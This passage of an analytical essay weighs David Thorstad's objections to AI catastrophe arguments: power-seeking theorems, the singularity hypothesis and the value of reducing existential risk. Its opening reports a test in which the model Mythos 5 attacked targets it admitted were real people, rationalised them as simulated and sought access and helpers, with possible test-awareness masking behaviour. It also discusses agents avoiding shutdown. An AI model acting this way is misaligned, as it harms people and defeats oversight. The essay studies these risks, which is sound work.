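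AISI (2026) then investigated how far a failure of alignment had contributed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results. This is a serious problem for the inference from GPT-4o's answers, because a model can give the right moral objection when asked and still act against it when it has a task to finish.

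The case is not clear-cut, because Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. If it really believed this, it made a factual mistake and may not have been indifferent to harm. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications for the belief were invalid. Moral understanding offers limited protection if a system can so easily persuade itself that the people it targets aren't real.

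Newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested. Better training would support Thorstad's view that goals go wrong less often as systems improve. If the models behaved well only because they suspected a test, the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

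None of this comes close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Mythos 5 looked for access and helpers to finish an exercise somebody had given it. It did not try to break out of its isolated test environment or attack AISI's own systems, and one careful maintainer was enough to keep the code out. In Thorstad's terms, some models will rob a bank under some conditions, which is a long way from trying to rule the world. But the result does bear on the 0.1 percent probability he gives premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. Anthropic did not set out to build a model that would do this, so it is hard to be almost certain that the premise is false.

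### A theorem about options

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power. Thorstad focuses on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, because most later theorems build on it.

Turner and colleagues model the world as a finite set of states. At each step, an agent receives the reward attached to its current state and chooses an action that takes it to the next one. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Someone who does not know which rewards the agent has can still ask how well it could do from a state *s*, averaging over all the rewards it might have and weighting each by its probability. Turner and colleagues define power in this way:

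Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would get by acting as well as possible from *s* onwards. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns only the future. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures reachable from state A include a relabelled copy of every future reachable from state B, then A has at least as much power as B for "most" rewards. "Most" here means that, whatever someone believes about the rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states give A more power as give B more power. They also proved, under some further conditions, that actions that keep more options open tend to be best in the same sense. In many models, an agent that shuts down stays in a single state for ever, so it has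 almost no options left, and avoiding shutdown is better for most rewards.

A simplified case, without the discounting and most of the structure, shows how the counting works. Suppose an agent must choose either shutdown or one of four other states, and stay there for ever. Each of the five states randomly gets one of five different rewards. All are equally likely to get the highest, so shutdown is best in 20 percent of the possible assignments and one of the other states is best in 80 percent.

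Thorstad objects that a designer could easily reverse this result by replacing the shutdown state with a network of 96 linked states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can never leave this network, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. There are now 100 states, and one of the harmless ones is best in 96 percent of shuffles. If the number of options predicts behaviour, people can deal with the threat by giving agents a large enough Dreamland. But a clever agent might see that 96 ways of counting sheep are much like one way of being switched off, in which case the number of options does not show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

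The Dreamland objection succeeds as a criticism of the counting. The 20 percent and the 96 percent depend on how finely someone divides up the harmless outcomes, and the agent itself need not change. Dreamland would still be a poor safety measure, because the real world offers far more than four alternatives and the network would have to be enormous. Nobody would pay for an agent that went straight there and did nothing useful.

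Thorstad also argues that the theorem supports the wrong premise. If agents avoid shutdown, people will find it hard to stop one that is already trying to disempower them, which helps support premise 5. But the theorem does not show that agents will try to disempower people in the first place. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents who care enough about the future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they offered little argument for this. Under their definition, an agent that wants to save the whales also gains power by getting into a better position to save them. Thorstad is right about this gap, although resistance to shutdown would be dangerous in itself because it would remove one of the main ways to correct a faulty system.

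His new objection in 2026 is that we can learn little about how a particular agent will behave by shuffling its values, because neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. With only those two options, helping is best in half of the shuffles. Adding blackmail and murder reduces that to a quarter, but doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime.

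That seems to be the best of the three objections. It also covers much of what he said in 2024 about theorems that ignore designers' choices. But it cannot show that training will succeed. The question becomes an empirical one about what training produces, and the AISI test is a small piece of evidence that training can fail to produce what its designers intended.

### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

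Later theorems deal with training more directly. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) extended the framework to trained agents that meet new situations. The objection about shuffled values is weaker against this work, but the objection about the wrong premise still applies. Thorstad noted in 2024 that their result concerned keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not pursuing power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that such theorems make fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals or the choices it faces, so they give limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and choices.

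Gallow's results partly support Thorstad. Gallow imagined a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asked which choices those desires would make rational. Its choices lean towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. But Gallow found no similar bias towards survival, resources, new technology or self-improvement. For example, gathering resources first would only delay an AI whose sole goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Thorstad concludes that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a dangerous way without assuming more about the AI. However, the bias towards keeping present desires supports the case that AI will seek power, because an AI with that bias has a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct its desires.

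Jonas Hallgren challenged Thorstad's approach in December 2024, in the comments on Thorstad's blog update on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hallgren agreed that the early arguments were not fully right, but thought that rejecting power-seeking on that basis went too far. He pointed to newer work on evolutionary pressures by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, and said that real systems provided plenty of evidence. He also suggested treating power-seeking as the minimising of free energy, a quantity that, according to one theory, all living things try to keep low. Thorstad replied that the evolutionary argument was a separate one that would need its own paper. He also said that if almost everything seeks power under a broader definition, someone still has to show that this kind of power-seeking would be catastrophic. Hallgren conceded that point.

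Thorstad did not address the claim about real systems, for which Hallgren had given no examples. He said he mostly chooses arguments from top journals and conferences. This gives him clear and careful arguments to criticise, but it is a poor way to find evidence about behaviour, because companies and government institutes publish tests like AISI's themselves.

Tarsney offers the most careful defence of instrumental convergence. He defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. An agent with random goals that maximises expected utility is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and something extra. If the first position offers more in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even run some risk to get there. Survival usually counts as a gain in power, because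 a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly what would have happened without it. Gallow found no general bias towards survival because an agent may have to give up something else to survive, and random desires may favour that instead.

Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict how agents with random goals will choose. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent and leaves the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and likes the rest equally should choose the first option, since the second leaves at least an 8 percent chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose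 the second, since the first would give it only an 11 percent chance of getting it. Predicting which option an agent will prefer therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

Power in Tarsney's sense also need not come at anyone's expense. If everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each friend has absolute power over the topping. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent gains power at least partly at another's expense.

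Tarsney's result predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Such power would help with nearly every goal, so most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted to seek it, unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up too much in the attempt. This is the closest result here to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because it concerns how much power an agent would want. It still assumes random goals, and Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like them, so Thorstad's point about training applies here too. The result is little help in predicting what future agents will do if they live among many rivals of similar strength. It matters most if one system could pull far ahead of everyone else, as the singularity hypothesis predicts.

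## Growth models and trend data: self-improving AI and whether risk later falls

A single AI system might pull far ahead of its rivals by improving itself. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) disputes the modern form of this idea, the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad defines it as requiring accelerating growth in the intelligence of AI systems until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them.

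Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is coherent and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the claim about how fast self-improving AI would become more intelligent. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years. In a model of Bostrom's, the same increase takes less than 18 months, and intelligence becomes infinite soon afterwards. Thorstad points out that fast growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

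### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad holds that implausible claims need strong evidence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and to fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but their research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad expects AI systems that do research to face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out regardless of who is looking for them.

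He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers made nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times faster. Physical limits are another obstacle, because mines, factories and power supplies take time to build, and the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

His fifth reason is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

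Thorstad thinks these doubts leave a singularity possible, but that its defenders need strong arguments to overcome them. He finds the two leading philosophical arguments too weak. David Chalmers argues that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, is poor evidence about a long series of later improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer.

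Bostrom's argument uses a simple formula:

Rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is quality-weighted design effort, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance could stay low because people could give a system more data or faster hardware, or streamline a simulated human brain. Thorstad finds such improvements plausible but sees no reason to expect an explosion from them. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough for one, which Thorstad considers little more than a restatement of the hypothesis.

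Bostrom gets growth that becomes infinite by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by supposing that systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, citing an 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research. This undermines Bostrom's historical evidence, though better evidence for fast growth could still exist.

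### Do the estimates need a singularity?

Ord does not assume a particular rate of growth when he estimates a 50 percent chance of AI that surpasses humanity and a 20 percent chance of then losing control. Carlsmith doesn't assume one in his six premises either, and Thorstad cites his report as an attempt to argue for the risk without relying on a singularity. Thorstad welcomes such attempts but thinks they face extra difficulties. Slower progress gives rivals time to compete and people time to react. Less powerful systems would have to rely on hacking, money, influence and weapons, and Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown how these could end humanity's future. He notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do so.

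These are reasons to lower the 40 percent probability Carlsmith gives premise 5, that power-seeking would grow until it disempowers nearly everyone. Halving that number would halve his total, to about 2.6 percent. Thorstad's other point, that today's safety research may be irrelevant to a distant danger, concerns when to act and doesn't change the probability. AI could also become dangerous because many copies can run at once. A company running millions of copies of a system as good as a skilled engineer would have an enormous workforce, even if no copy were much more intelligent than a person.

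Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author make a similar point in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety as a strong one and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring changes that matter for safety.

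In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad dismissed the weak version as an attempt to back away from what people had originally claimed. He said that anyone defending it is making an entirely different claim, which needs its own discussion. He may be right that people have backed away, but a weaker claim is more likely to be true, and his paper does little to show that fast progress without a singularity would be safe.

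### One exponent

A simple equation shows what is in dispute. Let A be the capability of AI systems that do AI research, and suppose that

dA/dt = A^p

The more capable the systems are, the faster they improve. Starting from A = 1, the outcome depends heavily on p:

| p | A at time 3 | A at time 4 | A at time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 19 | 32 |
| 1 | 20 | 55 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 98 | 3,125 | infinite |

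The systems improve themselves in all three cases, but their percentage growth rates change differently. The rate halves by time 5 if p is 0.8, stays constant if p is 1, and keeps rising if p is 1.2. Constant percentage growth is exponential, which Thorstad counts as accelerating only in a weak sense. Most accounts of the singularity assume faster growth, like that in the bottom row. Capability in that row would become infinite at time 5, which is impossible, so the equation would have to stop holding before then, though capability might already have grown enormously.

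Diminishing returns lower p but don't necessarily take it below 1. Suppose research labour grows as A^γ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides progress by A^β. Then p = 1 + γ − β. If doubling capability doubles research labour, γ is 1, so β = 0.8 gives p = 1.2 and β = 1.2 gives p = 0.8. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the first case research labour grows fast enough to make up for it.

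Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch AI, raised this objection in the comments on *Summary* (Harris 2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper. Sevilla said that standard growth models predict accelerating growth despite strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most human work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, and that his paper was about technology rather than the economy. He also warned against confusing accelerating growth, where the growth rate keeps rising, with accelerated growth, where the rate has jumped to a higher level, such as a steady 10 percent a year.

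That distinction is correct, but a sudden jump to very fast growth could also be dangerous. Another commenter questioned the bottlenecks, because developers can often work around a shortage. If they run out of data, they can design algorithms that need less of it or use more computing power to generate more.

*Rebooting the Singularity* estimates the returns to research. Its key parameter is r, the number of times capability doubles when total research effort doubles. In the simple model above, r is 1/β, so with γ = 1 growth accelerates if r is greater than 1. A draft gave r as 1.51 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. A commenter read the middle estimate in the original source as 1.077 and pointed out that the 90 percent confidence interval should run from 0.82 (not 0.082, as in the draft) to 2.42. Davidson's co-author agreed that the draft contained two errors but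 defended using a simpler estimate from the same source. The corrected interval extends from below 1 to above it, and returns in linear programming may be a poor guide to returns in frontier AI.

The result also depends on γ, because growth accelerates in this model only if γ times r is greater than 1. The same commenter doubted that copies of one AI researcher would add as much as different people, since the copies would share the same blind spots. The co-author replied that companies also face diminishing returns when they hire, because the best engineers are scarce and each new hire tends to be less able. With r at 1.51, γ could fall to about 0.66 before acceleration stopped, but with r at 1.077 it could fall only to about 0.93. A modest change in how much copies are assumed to add could therefore determine whether the model produces an explosion.

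### Fast progress, but is it accelerating?

AI has improved quickly since Thorstad's paper appeared, and much of the progress came from better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can get the same performance a year later with a sixth of the computing power. At that rate, efficiency would improve a thousandfold in less than four years.

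This weakens two of Thorstad's doubts. He suggested that algorithms might already be close to the best possible, which is hard to believe after gains of this size. He also relied heavily on the slowing of Moore's law, which matters less if most of the progress comes from software. But a steady sixfold gain each year is exponential growth. It does not show that ideas are as easy to find as before, because AI companies have also put more effort into research. Thorstad also points out that, in the leading equations relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, a shortage of one input can hold back progress.

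Thorstad writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but he allows that others might disagree and notes that a nontrivial minority of AI researchers endorse it. Because r and γ are so uncertain, the growth data alone cannot show that those researchers are wrong.

### Why a high risk can lower the value of reducing it

Someone who accepts Ord's estimate still has to work out how much good it does to reduce the risk. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a model from Ord in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is only 4v if r is 20 percent.

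Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f. They gain an extra chance fr of surviving it. Surviving is worth v/r, the value of this century plus the expected value of all the later ones, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

The starting level of risk cancels out, so cutting risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v, a tenth of the value of a century, whether the risk falls from 20 to 18 percent or from 2 to 1.8 percent. That is still a great deal, but it isn't the astronomical value that many longtermists claim. A smaller cut would be worth proportionally less, and nobody knows how to remove a tenth of all existential risk.

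If people instead cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the cut is worth less the higher the risk is. This is awkward for Thorstad's wider critique, because his own guess at the total risk was a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's, which in this model makes each percentage point removed about a hundred times more valuable. However, removing a whole point would be impossible at a risk that low, and removing even a tenth of a point might be much harder.

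Longtermists can avoid the low value by accepting the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The table shows what a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is then worth, if the risk is 20 percent per century until the dangerous period ends:

| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
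| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

Reducing existential risk has very high value only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad finds little reason to expect both. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but Thorstad calculates that uniting the largest countries with the rest of the world would make existential risk at most 20 times more important to them, far short of the fall in risk required. Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, but Thorstad objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, while most of the feared risk comes from technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but it is hard to see how colonies on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence.

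### Could AI end the dangerous period?

*High risk, low reward* leaves for later the argument that AI itself might end the danger. Matthew Rendall took up that argument in 2024. He first criticised Thorstad's treatment of space in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall 2024), then published a broader reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a week later. Rendall argues that nuclear war is a danger as long as the weapons exist, while superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity passes through once. If people survive its arrival, or if it turns out to be impossible, the risk may not return.

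This reply is incomplete on its own because the other dangers would remain. By Ord's figures, everything except AI poses a risk of about 7 percent per century. If that risk continued after a single dangerous century, cutting this century's total risk by a tenth would be worth only about 0.2v. Rendall therefore adds that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might remove the other risks, and puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 to 10 percent.

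If there is a 5 percent chance that the 200v case is correct and a 95 percent chance that a one-tenth cut in risk is worth only 0.1v, the cut is worth about 10v on average. Thorstad would have to give the 200v case a probability below 1 in 2,000 to keep its contribution to that average below 0.1v. Rendall bases the 5 percent figure only on personal judgement, but Thorstad would also need to defend a probability below 1 in 2,000.

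In the October 2025 interview, Thorstad said that people often tell him they don't need a singularity to worry about AI, and then rely on AI to make the future safe. He thinks this brings the singularity back in, because only a singularity would explain such enormous powers. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI to protect humanity for a billion years, but slow progress could eventually produce the same powers without accelerating growth. Slow progress would make the dangerous period longer, but the table still gives a value of 27v for a period of ten centuries.

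### Zeros to spare

Many longtermists answer that the future could be so large that Thorstad's corrections hardly matter. Thorstad criticizes, among others, Bostrom's estimate that even an Earth-bound humanity could have 10^16 future lives if it lasts a billion years, so that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. He points out that risk would have to stay low for that whole period. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a risk of less than two in a million per century. He also argues that populations may shrink as people grow richer.

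In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that there is only a 10 percent chance that lasting safety is possible, and only a 10 percent chance that a humanity saved from one catastrophe would survive until then. Together, these assumptions make reducing risk 100 times less valuable. But some estimates allow for 10^52 future people, so dividing by 100 makes almost no difference. Assuming only a 1 percent chance that people will try to fill the universe with happy minds reduces the value by just another factor of 100.

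Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeros". He agrees that longtermists can give up several zeros in response to any one of his arguments, but doubts that they can keep doing so for all of them. They start with 52 zeros, so they can give up many, but this reply has a weakness. It lets small probabilities of gigantic populations outweigh everything else, which some people would take as a reason to distrust the whole calculation.

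In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mathers (2025) asked whether leading organisations or longtermists had ever answered these arguments properly. Replies pointed to earlier papers and forum comments, but nobody identified a major published response written after Thorstad's work. Philip Trammell, an economist who knows Thorstad well, thought that earlier work had already refuted every important argument. Trammell's main example was that donating to asteroid monitoring does more good in the long term than the best global health charities do in the short term. When others objected that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, Trammell answered that the example was a reply to a different Thorstad paper, not a defence of reducing AI risk or even of longtermism.

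The replies from Rendall, Bentham's Bulldog and Trammell are about the value of preventing a catastrophe. They could all be right without giving a reason to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent rather than 1 percent. Trammell later explained why nobody had written a direct response. At first, people who knew the literature saw little in Thorstad's arguments that needed answering. By the time the arguments had spread and a response seemed worthwhile, the few philosophers who might have written one had mostly moved on, largely because AI was advancing faster than they expected and they thought work on AI itself was more valuable.
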